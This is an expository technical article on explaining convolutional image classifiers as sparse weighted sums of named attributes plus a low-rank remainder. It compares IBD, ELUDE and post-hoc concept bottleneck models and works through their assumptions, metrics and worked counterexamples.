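# Explaining an Image Classifier as a Weighted Sum of Named Attributes and a Linear Remainder

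## What a linear explanation of an image classifier claims

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "bedroom", "forest path" or "zebra". For most of the 2010s, the standard design was the convolutional neural network, which learns millions of numerical parameters from labelled photographs. Nobody writes down the rule such a network uses to tell bedrooms from kitchens, and reading its parameters one by one does not reveal it, so researchers have looked for shorter descriptions of what a trained classifier does.

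One possible description of an image classifier is a weighted sum of attributes. An attribute is a property of an image that people can name and label, such as "sky", "bed" or "orange bill"; many papers call it a "concept". The description gives each attribute a positive or negative weight for each class, adds up the weights of the attributes present in an image, and picks the class with the highest total. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used six attributes to match almost all of the outputs of a scene classifier reduced to a choice between indoor and outdoor. Sky, tree and building counted towards outdoor, and floor, wall and ceiling towards indoor. Attributes leave more of a harder classifier's outputs unexplained, and some methods then add a remainder, a small set of unnamed features taken from the network.

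### The classifier and its last layer

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records, at each position, how strongly the pixels match the pattern in each grid. The next layer does the same to the resulting maps, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Near the end, many networks average each map over all positions, which gives a list of numbers called the feature vector $f(x)$ of the image $x$. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer network common in this literature, the list has 512 entries.

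The last layer turns this list into one score per class:

$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a list of weights for class $k$, with one weight for each entry of the feature vector, and $b_k$ is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The network outputs the class with the highest score. Everything before the weighted sum is a feature extractor, which is often very complicated. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division, into an extractor and a prediction head, to put a wide range of explanation methods into one notation.

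Explanations use the feature vector partly for convenience. Writing $w_k$ as a sum of vectors splits the class score into corresponding parts that add up to the full score. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, call this the simple case and build their method on it. At an earlier layer, nonlinear steps lie between the features and the score, so the effect of one part would generally depend on the others.

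There is also an empirical reason. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. They attributed this to the last layer being linear, so that training pushes the earlier layers towards features that a linear rule can use. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that in the much deeper ResNet-152, a linear classifier's accuracy on 300 classes peaked only at the very end, after layer 151.

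Those two results concern classes. For attributes, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) examined single units, each of which produces one of the maps described above. In the first convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, people found recognizable meanings in 57 units, of which 36 responded to colours and two to objects. In the fifth and last convolutional layer, they found meanings in 194 units, of which 114 responded to objects. Most attributes in this literature are objects and their parts, so the end of the network is a reasonable place to look for them.

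An explanation at this layer takes the feature vector as given, so it doesn't cover how the convolutional layers compute it.

### Where attributes come from

Attributes entered object recognition around 2009, initially for purposes other than explanation. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted systems that could describe objects they could not name, and paid online workers to label photographs of twenty kinds of object with 64 attributes of shape, part and material. In the same year Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used 85 attributes of 50 animal classes to recognize animals for which the system had no training pictures. Named attributes did not fully separate the classes. Even with attribute labels supplied by people, a simple classifier told Farhadi's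 twenty classes apart with only 74% accuracy, since a cat and a dog can share every attribute on the list. Farhadi and colleagues added 1,000 unnamed "discriminative" attributes. Each was a random split of the data, such as cats against dogs, and they kept the splits that a linear rule predicted well on held-out images. Three years later Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert, in *Augmented Attribute Representations*, held the named attributes fixed and learned extra features to represent information the named ones missed. In their illustration, a zebra and a white tiger differ in only one of five named attributes and need the extra features to tell them apart, while an elephant is distinct without them. The remainder in a modern explanation plays a similar role, except that its target is the output of an existing network rather than the true class of the object.

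The word "attribute" can refer to a label or a score. An attribute label is a person's annotation, 0 or 1. An attribute score is a graded value that a linear rule computes from the feature vector. Labels are noisy, and the online workers in the 2009 study agreed with each other on only 84.1% of them. This noise will cause some of the mismatch between any explanation and any classifier.

### Two claims

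The first claim is that attributes are linearly decodable. For an attribute $j$, there should be a direction $v_j$ in feature space, called its attribute vector, and a threshold $t_j$ such that $v_j \cdot f(x)$ is above $t_j$ for images with the attribute and below $t_j$ for images without it. Real attributes satisfy this to a degree. Ramaswamy and colleagues explicitly assume linear decodability, and several earlier methods make the same assumption.

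The second claim is about the classifier's outputs. Write $a_j(x)$ for the label of attribute $j$ on image $x$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the network outputs. Then there should be weights $W_{kj}$ and constants $c_k$ for which

$$\hat{y}(x) \approx \arg\max_k \Big( \sum_j W_{kj}\, a_j(x) + c_k \Big)$$

holds on most images, where "arg max" picks the class with the largest total. With a remainder the claim becomes weaker: attributes and a few unnamed features together reproduce the outputs.

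Either claim can hold without the other. A feature vector might encode every piece of furniture in a room while the last layer gives weight only to the colour of the walls. The furniture attributes can then be recovered from the vector, but a weighted sum of them doesn't match the outputs. Conversely, suppose one entry of the feature vector counts how many of "sky" and "tree" are present, and the output depends only on that entry. The output is then a weighted sum of the two attributes, but when the count is one, it is impossible to tell from the count which of them is in the picture.

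Kůr and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Their first question, which they call concept detection, is whether the network's internal representation retains information about the attribute. Their second, model completeness, is how well the attributes can reproduce the model's outputs. Both are broader than the linear versions, because detection may use a nonlinear rule and completeness allows any permitted form of prediction head. The linear versions assert more and are therefore easier to refute.

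A rule can also satisfy the first claim by detecting a different attribute from the one it is named after. In the 2009 photographs, wheels belonged to cars, motorbikes, buses and trains, so the labels "wheel" and "metal" had a correlation of 0.71. A wheel detector trained on such pictures can succeed by detecting metal, but it will then fail on a wooden carriage. Farhadi and colleagues tested for this on a second set of images, where the true correlation was only 0.17, and found that the outputs of their two detectors still had a correlation of 0.56. This fell to 0.28 when they restricted each detector to features that distinguish, for example, cars with visible wheels from cars without. They used hand-designed features from before the deep-learning era, but an attribute vector learned from a network's features can have the same error, because it also comes from labelled photographs in which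 properties occur together.

### Readable is not the same as used

Most photographs of ducks also show water. A classifier that separates water birds from land birds can therefore rely on the bird, the water, or both, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs does not show which.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this case with composite images, which place cut-out birds on chosen backgrounds. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures in which every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land, then tested it on all four combinations. On the worst of the four it was right 38.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% on the worse of the two bird types. A network trained on grey backgrounds from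 the start reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned to tell the birds apart almost as well as the second, even though the background often outweighed the bird in ordinary pictures.

A second experiment in the same paper used artificial images, each with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. In training, each digit always appeared with the same garment. On test images that broke this pairing, the network's accuracy in the worst group was 0%. Yet a linear rule trained on the network's features, using images with all combinations equally represented, identified the garment with high accuracy. The result was weaker when the garments were replaced with small photographs of cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than the digits. A perfect pairing in training then left too little information about the vehicle in the features for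 a linear rule to identify it reliably.

So an attribute can be linearly decodable from a network's representation and have almost no effect on the result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about probes in general: a probe shows that information is present, but showing that the model depends on it requires other evidence, such as a change to the representation that alters the model's behaviour.

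The duck case is also a difficulty for the second claim. On ordinary photographs, a weighted sum that uses "water" and one that uses "webbed feet" could match the classifier about equally well, so fitting its outputs on those photographs cannot distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires images that show one property without the other, or an intervention on the network.

### Fitting and scoring an explanation

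A weighted sum of attributes is a global explanation, meaning it is intended to describe the classifier on all images. A heatmap that marks the pixels behind a single prediction is a local explanation. The weighted sum can also explain a single prediction, since it lists the attributes present in that image and their weights.

To find the weights, researchers need images with attribute labels, which a classifier's own training images seldom have. They therefore run the finished classifier on a different, labelled collection, called the probe dataset, and fit the explanation there. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that different probe datasets lead to very different explanations.

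Four datasets recur:

- Places365, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, built for scene recognition, has about 1.8 million training photographs in 365 scene categories; here it serves to train the classifiers that need explaining.
- ADE20K, from Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, consists of about 25,000 scene photographs in which a single expert outlined and named the objects and many of their parts.
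- Broden, which the Network Dissection team assembled, merges ADE20K with four other collections under 1,197 labels that range from colours and textures to whole scenes.
- CUB, hosted by Caltech, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, each with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as the colour of the belly.

Even expert labels are not fully consistent. When the ADE20K annotator relabeled 61 images after six months, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before. CUB has a different problem, as Caltech notes, because some of its images also appear in ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks are first trained. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the images used to test it.

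With hundreds of attributes available, an unrestricted fit would give nearly all of them some weight, and the result would be unreadable. The usual remedy is a sparsity penalty, also called an L1 penalty, which adds a term proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, $\lambda \sum_{k,j} |W_{kj}|$, to the quantity that the fit minimizes. An attribute gets a weight of exactly zero if including it would improve the fit by less than it would increase the penalty. In the indoor–outdoor example, Ramaswamy and colleagues started with 112 attributes, and six kept a nonzero weight. The strength $\lambda$ is a judgement call, which they made by looking for the point where extra attributes stopped improving the fit much. When two attributes usually occur together, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, so a missing attribute is not necessarily irrelevant.

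Agreement is the share of images on which the explanation gives the same class as the classifier, whether or not that class is correct. If the network labels a garage "bedroom", a faithful explanation should do so too. The six attributes reached 95.7% agreement. This figure needs a baseline for comparison, because an explanation that always gives the most frequent class already scores well on an imbalanced probe dataset.

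Agreement should also be compared with a ceiling, which is the agreement reached by an unrestricted linear layer that sees the full feature vector and learns from the same probe images. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured a ceiling of 97.7% for the indoor–outdoor classifier, so the six attributes fell two points short of it. For a classifier with 16 scene groups, the ceiling was 78.0%.

The ceiling is below 100% even though the network's own last layer is linear. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to the change of data, since the new layer learns from some 12,000 ADE20K images, while the network learned from Places365. Merging classes can add to the gap. If the predicted group is the one containing the highest-scoring class, a single weighted sum per group may not reproduce that rule exactly. They call the ceiling an upper bound, which is slightly too strong. The attribute labels come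 from people who looked at the picture, not from $f(x)$, so a weighted sum of labels could in principle exceed the ceiling.

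## How the explanation is built

Three methods combine named attributes with a remainder. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD, 2018) splits the weights of the network's last layer into a part made of attributes and a remainder. ELUDE (2022) splits the network's decisions in a similar way. The hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck, or PCBM-h (2022), replaces the last layer with a new one built with both parts.

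### Splitting the class weights

IBD rewrites each class's weight vector $w_k$ in terms of attribute vectors, which Zhou and colleagues first had to learn. They used the 660 object and part labels in Broden that had at least ten images. Broden's annotators had outlined each object, so the labels apply to places within an image. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 produces 512 maps with 7 × 7 positions each, so every position has 512 numbers and its own labels. For each attribute, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate positions that show it from positions that don't. They used 20 negative examples for every positive one and searched for difficult negatives in five rounds. They then centred the classifier's weights and scaled them to length one to get the attribute vector $v_j$.

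The next step is to find coefficients $\beta_{kj}$ for

$$w_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, v_j + r_k, \qquad \beta_{kj} \ge 0$$

The procedure is greedy. It starts with the attribute vector closest to $w_k$, then repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the remaining error, recomputing all coefficients at each step. The vector $r_k$ is the error left when the list ends. Zhou and colleagues allowed only positive coefficients because they considered the absence of an attribute harder to understand than its presence.

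Multiplying both sides by $f(x)$ splits the class score in the same way:

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, v_j \cdot f(x) + r_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$$

In one photograph that a network classified as "topiary garden", "hedge" contributed 21% of the score, "palm" 8%, "tail" 7%, four other attributes together 19%, and the remainder 46%. Since $f(x)$ is an average over positions, each contribution also splits by position, and Zhou and colleagues drew a heatmap for each attribute.

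The split is exact for any set of vectors, even random ones, because $r_k$ is defined as the difference. The size of $r_k$ is more informative. It averaged 65.9% for a ResNet-50, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that most of the network's behaviour was orthogonal to the explained attributes.

That conclusion needs some care, since the ban on negative coefficients can itself create a remainder. Suppose that features have only two entries, that the vectors for "bed" and "sky" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that the weight vector for "bedroom" is $(3, -2)$. With negative coefficients allowed, the explanation is three times "bed" minus twice "sky", and the remainder is zero. IBD can use only "bed", so its remainder is $(0, -2)$, which is minus twice "sky". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared several explanation methods in *UFO* and found that the attributes chosen with and without this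 constraint generally did not overlap at all.

The length of $r_k$ also doesn't determine how much it changes scores from image to image. If the features of real photographs hardly vary along $r_k$, even a long remainder adds nearly the same amount to every image's score. IBD's second step can't detect this because it uses only the weights. For the same reason, $r_k$ can be perpendicular to the chosen attribute vectors while its contribution still rises and falls with theirs across images.

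### Splitting the decisions

ELUDE does not use attribute vectors. Its inputs are the labels $a(x)$ that people gave to the probe images, and its target is the class $\hat{y}(x)$ that the network outputs. The obvious way to combine attributes with features would be to fit both sets of weights at once:

$$\min_{W,\,R} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}(x_i),\; W a(x_i) + R f(x_i)\big)$$

CE stands for cross-entropy, a measure of error that approaches zero as the total for the target class rises further above the others. The formulas here and below omit the constants. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this joint fit because it has a solution that ignores the attributes, in which $W$ is zero and $R$ is the network's own last layer multiplied by a large number. The network's own choice then has the highest total on every image, and increasing the multiplier brings the error as close to zero as desired.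 A sparsity penalty on $W$ would make the problem worse because it would penalize the use of attributes but not features.

Joint training has this effect in practice too. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) trained several kinds of model that combine attributes with unnamed features. One task was to add two handwritten digits, where the attributes fully determine the answer. Even there, models flexible enough to compute the sum from the attributes relied heavily on the unnamed features when trained only for accuracy.

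ELUDE therefore fits the attributes first:

$$\min_{W} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}(x_i),\; W a(x_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

It then freezes $W$ and fits the remainder:

$$\min_{U,\,V} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}(x_i),\; W a(x_i) + (U^{\top}V)^{\top} f(x_i)\big)$$

The matrix $U$ has $r$ rows and turns the feature vector into $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank of the remainder. The matrix $V$ turns those numbers into one score per class. Without a limit on $r$, the second stage could reconstruct the original last layer, which would be as hard to understand as before. A person interpreting a remainder of rank 8 has eight numbers per image to consider instead of 512.

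Ramaswamy and colleagues note in *UFO* that the sparsity penalty applies to each class separately. Each class can therefore use few attributes even when the combined list is long. For the classifier with 16 scene groups, 29 of the 112 attributes had a nonzero weight for at least one group.

### The indoor–outdoor rule by hand

The indoor–outdoor classifier from the previous section is simple enough to check by hand. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the weights of its six attributes, and a positive total means "outdoor":

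$$2.14\,\text{sky} - 1.59\,\text{floor} + 1.44\,\text{tree} - 1.32\,\text{wall} + 0.87\,\text{building} - 0.61\,\text{ceiling} + c$$

Each name stands for a label of 0 or 1. They do not report the constant $c$, but the weights alone are enough to compare images:

| Image | Attributes present | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Street | sky, tree, building | $4.45 + c$ |
| Windowless room | floor, wall, ceiling | $-3.52 + c$ |
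| Room with a garden view | floor, wall, ceiling, sky, tree | $0.06 + c$ |
| Close-up of rocks in a stream | none of the six | $c$ |

The street and the windowless room get the correct answer for any constant $c$ between −4.45 and 3.52. In the room with a view, the attributes' contributions nearly cancel, so $c$ determines the answer. It also determines the answer for the rocks and every other picture with none of the six attributes.

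Six yes-or-no attributes allow only 64 combinations, so a 64-row table could replace the formula. Two images with the same attribute values always get the same answer, however different they look. The main appeal of labels over scores is that the inputs are plain facts about the picture and a reader can work through the whole rule.

The weights are harder to interpret one at a time. In this kind of model, a weight is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so adding "sky" multiplies the odds of "outdoor" by $e^{2.14}$, or about 8.5, if the other labels stay the same. "Ceiling" has the smallest weight, although a ceiling is strong evidence of being indoors. This is probably because ceilings usually appear with floors and walls, which already have negative weights. The penalty also pulls every weight towards zero, so a small weight doesn't mean that an attribute is weak evidence by itself.

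### Replacing the last layer

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, had a different aim. They wanted to convert a trained network into a model that people can inspect and edit without losing accuracy. For each attribute, they took 50 images that show it and 50 that do not, and trained a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that separates two groups by the widest margin. The attribute vector $v_j$ is perpendicular to this boundary, and the attribute score is

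$$z_j(x) = \frac{v_j \cdot f(x)}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

If the features come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the vector CLIP produces for a word such as "stripes" can serve as the attribute vector, so no labelled images are needed.

The next stage fits sparse weights $W$ from the scores to the true classes $y$. Its penalty is mostly the sum of absolute weights, with a small share for their squares. This gives the plain version of the model, called PCBM. For the hybrid version, Yuksekgonul and colleagues freeze $W$ and add a full linear layer $R$ on the features:

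$$\min_{R} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,\; W z(x_i) + R f(x_i)\big)$$

PCBM-h puts no limit on the rank of the linear remainder $R$, only a mild penalty on the squares of its weights. PCBM and PCBM-h have the same attribute weights, so removing $R$ from PCBM-h gives back PCBM.

ELUDE is designed to reproduce the original network's errors, while PCBM-h is trained to predict the correct answers. A PCBM-h that is as accurate as the original network may still make different mistakes, and its weights describe the new model. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection against concept bottlenecks in general, since replacing the last layer means that the explained model is no longer the one in use.

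Using scores instead of labels has a less obvious consequence. Each score is a linear function of $f(x)$, so the two parts of PCBM-h combine into a single weight vector per class:

$$\sum_j W_{kj}\frac{v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2} + R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the row of $R$ for class $k$. PCBM-h is therefore an ordinary linear layer on the features, written as a sum of two parts. Without the penalty on $R$, the lowest achievable error would be the same for any list of attributes, including a meaningless one, because $R$ could make up any difference. Even without $R$, the scores can contain information beyond the attributes they are named after. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that, under certain linearity assumptions, a classifier can recover the network's exact output from enough random directions. ELUDE's labels don't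 have this problem because people assign them by looking at the picture, but this means a person, or some substitute, must label each new image.

| Choice | IBD | ELUDE | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the attributes | vectors learned from outlined regions | 0/1 labels | scores computed from the features |
| Target of the fit | the network's class weights | the network's predicted classes | the true classes |
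| Attribute weights | positive only | positive or negative | positive or negative |
| How the list stays short | greedy selection | sparsity penalty | mostly a sparsity penalty |
| Remainder | one leftover vector per class | low-rank map, fitted second | full linear layer, fitted second |
| Sum of the two parts | the original score, exactly | an approximation of the decision | a new classifier |
| Needed for a new image | the image | the image and its labels | the image |

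These choices strongly affect which attributes an explanation contains. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifiers in six ways, varying the form of the attributes (labels, probabilities or unbounded scores) and the target (the predicted class or the full output). The three most important attributes for "bedroom" were "bed", "building" (with a negative weight) and "pillow" when labels were fitted to the full output, but "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan" when labels were fitted to the predicted class. For the 365-class model, two explanations typically shared only one of their ten most important attributes. Some of this disagreement arises because each form of attribute had its own list of candidates, but that can't explain the "bedroom" example, where both explanations used labels.

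### Credit for shared information

ELUDE and PCBM-h both fit the attributes first, so they credit the attributes with any information that the attributes share with the features. The order can change the explanation a lot, and the data don't determine which order is right. For the indoor–outdoor classifier, the six attributes alone came within two points of the ceiling, which leaves very little for the remainder to explain. If the features were fitted first, the attributes would add almost nothing.

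The attributes-first figure is still useful if readers take it as the share of decisions that named attributes *can* account for, rather than the share for which the network uses them. For example, if the network relies on the water around a duck, the fit may still put weight on "webbed feet".

### Attributes inside the remainder

Ramaswamy and colleagues write that the remainder's subspace in ELUDE is not correlated with any of the attributes, but the second objective does not enforce this. Fitting the attributes first would give some protection if that stage had no penalty. At the best unpenalized fit, slightly changing any attribute's weight does not improve the fit, so a remainder that merely copied an attribute would not initially improve it either.

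The sparsity penalty removes that protection. It holds the weights closer to zero than the best fit would, and the second stage has no such penalty. Suppose the best weight for "sky" is 3.0, but the penalty holds it at 2.14. If "sky" is linearly decodable from the features, the remainder can reduce the error by adding the missing 0.86. It can also bring back attributes that the penalty removed altogether. A low rank limits this effect but does not rule it out.

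Ramaswamy and colleagues offer some evidence that the remainder of the 16-group classifier mostly concerns things other than the named attributes. They used Grad-CAM, a method that marks the image regions behind a score, and measured how far the marked regions overlapped with labelled objects. The overlap averaged 8.8% for the original network and 6.5% for the remainder, a modest drop, and was lower for the remainder on 21 of 29 objects. The exceptions were mostly background objects such as wall, sky, floor and ceiling, which are among the attributes that ELUDE's explanations use most. The remainder may be responding to unnamed context near the edges of the picture, where these objects tend to be, or it may be encoding the attributes themselves. Heatmaps can't distinguish between the two. A more direct test would be to predict each attribute label from the $r$ numbers $Uf(x)$, using only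 data that ELUDE already has.

PCBM-h has the same weakness. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that information about an attribute can stay in the remainder after someone deletes the attribute's weight. They also report that on two sets of small photographs, the remainder changed predictions mainly when the attribute part had low confidence and was probably wrong. That is reassuring about the final answers but is little evidence of what the remainder contains, because a remainder that duplicated the attributes would usually support the same class and so leave the prediction unchanged.

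Later work has tried several remedies. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, tested three ways of separating the two parts during training:

- Whitening transforms the attribute outputs and the remainder together so that their entries become uncorrelated.
- A correlation penalty adds the squared covariances between attributes and remainder to the training error.
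- A mutual-information penalty also targets nonlinear dependence, which the other two can miss.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, take almost the opposite approach and model the dependence instead of suppressing it. Their network treats attribute scores $z_c$ and remainder values $z_r$ as draws from one joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. When a person corrects the attributes, the expected remainder moves to

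$$\mu_r + \Sigma_{rc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,(z_c - \mu_c)$$

so remainder values that usually rise with an attribute also rise when someone corrects it upwards. This seems the more realistic assumption for photographs, where a useful unnamed feature will often be correlated with a named one. However, it requires training a new model, so it doesn't explain an existing classifier.

Debot and Marra limit how much a model uses its remainder, whatever the remainder contains. During training, they penalize the difference between the model's predictions and those it makes when the remainder no longer depends on the image. In one test, a linear model predicted from photographs of celebrities whether a person was young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed features. Adding the penalty shifted the large weights to attributes such as "gray hair" and lowered accuracy only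 from 84.94% to 84.75%. Two models with nearly equal accuracy can thus differ greatly in how much they rely on the attributes and how much on the remainder.

A remainder may consist of combinations of attributes even if it copies no single attribute. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that applies when exactly one of two attributes is present. No weighted sum of the two attributes can express this rule, but a remainder can, with one feature for "the first without the second" and another for "the second without the first". The attribute list is complete in this case, and the remainder is needed only because the attribute part is linear. The features in ELUDE's remainder are therefore not necessarily unlabelled attributes.

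### Directions without a fixed meaning

To find out what the remainder contains, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest and lowest values along each row of $U$. At rank 4, the top images for one row showed castle-like buildings, and the bottom images for another showed people eating. The researchers suggest labelling such patterns and adding them to the attributes.

The difficulty is that the fit does not determine these directions. Take any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$ and replace $U$ with $MU$ and $V$ with $M^{-\top}V$, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $M$. The product stays the same:

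$$(MU)^{\top}(M^{-\top}V) = U^{\top}M^{\top}M^{-\top}V = U^{\top}V$$

Every image's scores are therefore unchanged, but the rows of $U$ are different. At rank 2, for example, $u_1 + u_2$ and $u_1 - u_2$ can replace $u_1$ and $u_2$. If castles have high values along $u_1$ and bowling alleys along $u_2$, the top images for $u_1 + u_2$ could be a mix of both. Which version training produces depends on the random starting values and details of the procedure. This ambiguity doesn't arise at rank 1, where only the direction's scale and sign can change. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no recognizable meaning in the directions at ranks 1 and 2.

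The rows of $U$ span a subspace that does not depend on $M$, so claims about the subspace are safer than claims about single directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the whole subspace from the 16-group classifier by reusing it to explain 14 classifiers with finer categories, where it did much better than a random subspace. They also showed the images with the highest remainder score for each class, such as shop windows for "shopping and dining". These images don't depend on $M$ either, but adding the same function of the features to every class's score can change which images score highest without changing the classifier's decision. Adding such a function doesn't change the difference between two classes' scores.

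Another solution is to fix the names before looking for the directions. Akash and colleagues have a language model propose 25 attributes for each class and use CLIP to estimate how strongly each position in an image matches each attribute. They hold these estimates fixed and learn only the feature directions that best reconstruct the network's activations from them. Mixing the directions would worsen the reconstruction, so each direction stays tied to its name. However, the names can be no more accurate than CLIP's matches, and the explanation can name only attributes that the language model proposed.

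### How large the remainder should be

For the rank of the remainder, Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a subtraction:

$$r \approx r_{\text{all}} - r_A$$

Here $r_{\text{all}}$ is the smallest rank at which features alone can mimic the classifier, and $r_A$ is the number of attributes with a nonzero weight. Each attribute is meant to replace one unnamed direction. For the 16-group classifier, they found $r_{\text{all}} = 32$ and $r_A = 29$, which gives a rank of 3. They used 8 instead because agreement was still rising at 3. They suggest that the 29 attributes did not cover all 16 groups.

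A more basic problem is that $U$ doesn't need 32 rows. A linear map from 512 features to 16 scores is a matrix with 16 columns, so its rank is at most 16, and a $U$ with 16 rows can give the same scores on every image as any $U$ with 32. Even 15 are enough, since only differences between scores affect the decision. The 32 must therefore come from the fitting procedure, perhaps because a wider $U$ was easier to train or because small differences in agreement decided where to stop. With 16 in place of 32, the rule gives 16 − 29 = −13, which would mean that no remainder is necessary, although the attributes alone matched less than half of this classifier's decisions.

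The subtraction also counts 29 attributes as 29 independent directions. But the attribute part also produces 16 scores, so its weight matrix has rank at most 16, however many attributes it uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues defend the count by saying that the sparsity penalty encourages independence among the chosen attributes. The penalty does discourage duplicates, but the list for commercial buildings and towns includes both "building" and "skyscraper".

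Plotting agreement against rank is a better guide, and they effectively relied on it. For the 16 groups, agreement passed 70% at rank 4 and 75% at rank 8, close to the ceiling of 78%. Although there are 512 features, at most 15 directions can matter, so a remainder of rank 8 uses more than half of them. With two classes the maximum is 1, so a single unnamed direction can reproduce the whole last layer, and a remainder of the lowest possible rank may be as hard to understand as the classifier itself.

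## Theory: when attributes can be read linearly and when that is enough

### The favourable case

In the favourable case, IBD's formula for the class weights has no remainder: $w_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj} v_j$, with coefficients of either sign. The class score then reduces to

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, z_j(x) + b_k, \qquad z_j(x) = v_j \cdot f(x)$$

This is exactly a weighted sum of attribute scores on every possible image. Geometrically, $w_k$ lies in the span of the attribute vectors, the set of all their weighted sums. When $w_k$ lies outside the span, finding the closest point in the span is a least-squares problem. Zhou and colleagues give the solution as the weights $\beta_k = C^{+} w_k$, where the columns of $C$ are the attribute vectors and $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$. The remainder $r_k = w_k - C\beta_k$ is the part of $w_k$ outside the span.

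Matching the classifier's decisions requires a weaker condition than matching its scores. The decision depends only on differences between scores, so it is enough for the differences $w_k - w_l$ to lie in the span.

A zero remainder is informative for a short list of attributes but much less so for a long one, because a long list can satisfy the span condition whatever its attributes represent. Zhou and colleagues had 660 attribute vectors for the 512 features of ResNet-18. If 512 of those vectors are independent, they span the whole feature space, and every possible class has a remainder of zero. Random directions would do the same. IBD still finds a remainder because it stops after a few attributes and allows only positive coefficients. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) explain in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that positive combinations reach only a cone,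 and a direction outside the cone cannot be recovered from the list. Covering a 512-dimensional space with positive combinations takes at least 513 vectors pointing in suitably varied directions.

### From scores to labels

The derivation uses graded scores, whereas ELUDE uses labels of 0 and 1. To see what the change costs, let $\mu_{j0}$ and $\mu_{j1}$ be the average scores of attribute $j$ on images without it and with it, and let $\Delta_j = \mu_{j1} - \mu_{j0}$. Each score then splits into three parts:

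$$z_j(x) = \mu_{j0} + \Delta_j\, a_j(x) + e_j(x)$$

Here $e_j(x)$ is the distance between this image's score and the average for its label. In the favourable case, the class score becomes

$$s_k(x) = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\Delta_j\, a_j(x) + \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, e_j(x) + \text{constant}$$

The first sum is an explanation in terms of the labels, with weights $W_{kj} = \beta_{kj}\Delta_j$, and the second sum is the part the labels don't capture. The explanation's top class is the same as the network's if its lead over each other class is larger than the most the second sum could reduce that lead.

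Some of the lost information concerns size. Because $f(x)$ is an average over positions, $z_j(x)$ is an average of local responses, so a sky that fills half the photograph will usually score higher than a strip above the rooftops, but both get the label 1. Suppose a network chooses "landscape" over "city" when the "sky" score exceeds the "building" score. One photograph has scores of 3 and 1, another has 1 and 3, and both show sky and buildings. The network puts them in different classes, but their labels are identical, so no function of the labels, linear or not, can match the network on both.

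The term $e_j(x)$ may also carry class information unrelated to the attribute, which is called leakage. Labels remove both this leakage and the legitimate detail about size.

### Two counterexamples

Take a network with three features, $f(x) = (a, b, a \text{ XOR } b)$. The third is 1 when exactly one of the attributes $a$ and $b$ is present, and the class depends only on the third. Both attributes are perfectly decodable, since each has its own entry in the feature vector. However, as in Debot and Marra's example of such a class, a weighted sum of the labels cannot reproduce it. It would need weights $W_a$ and $W_b$ and a constant $c$ with

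$$c < 0, \quad W_a + c > 0, \quad W_b + c > 0, \quad W_a + W_b + c < 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $W_a + W_b + 2c > 0$, and adding the outer two gives $W_a + W_b + 2c < 0$. The two inequalities contradict each other, so a linear rule on the labels gets at most three of the four cases right.

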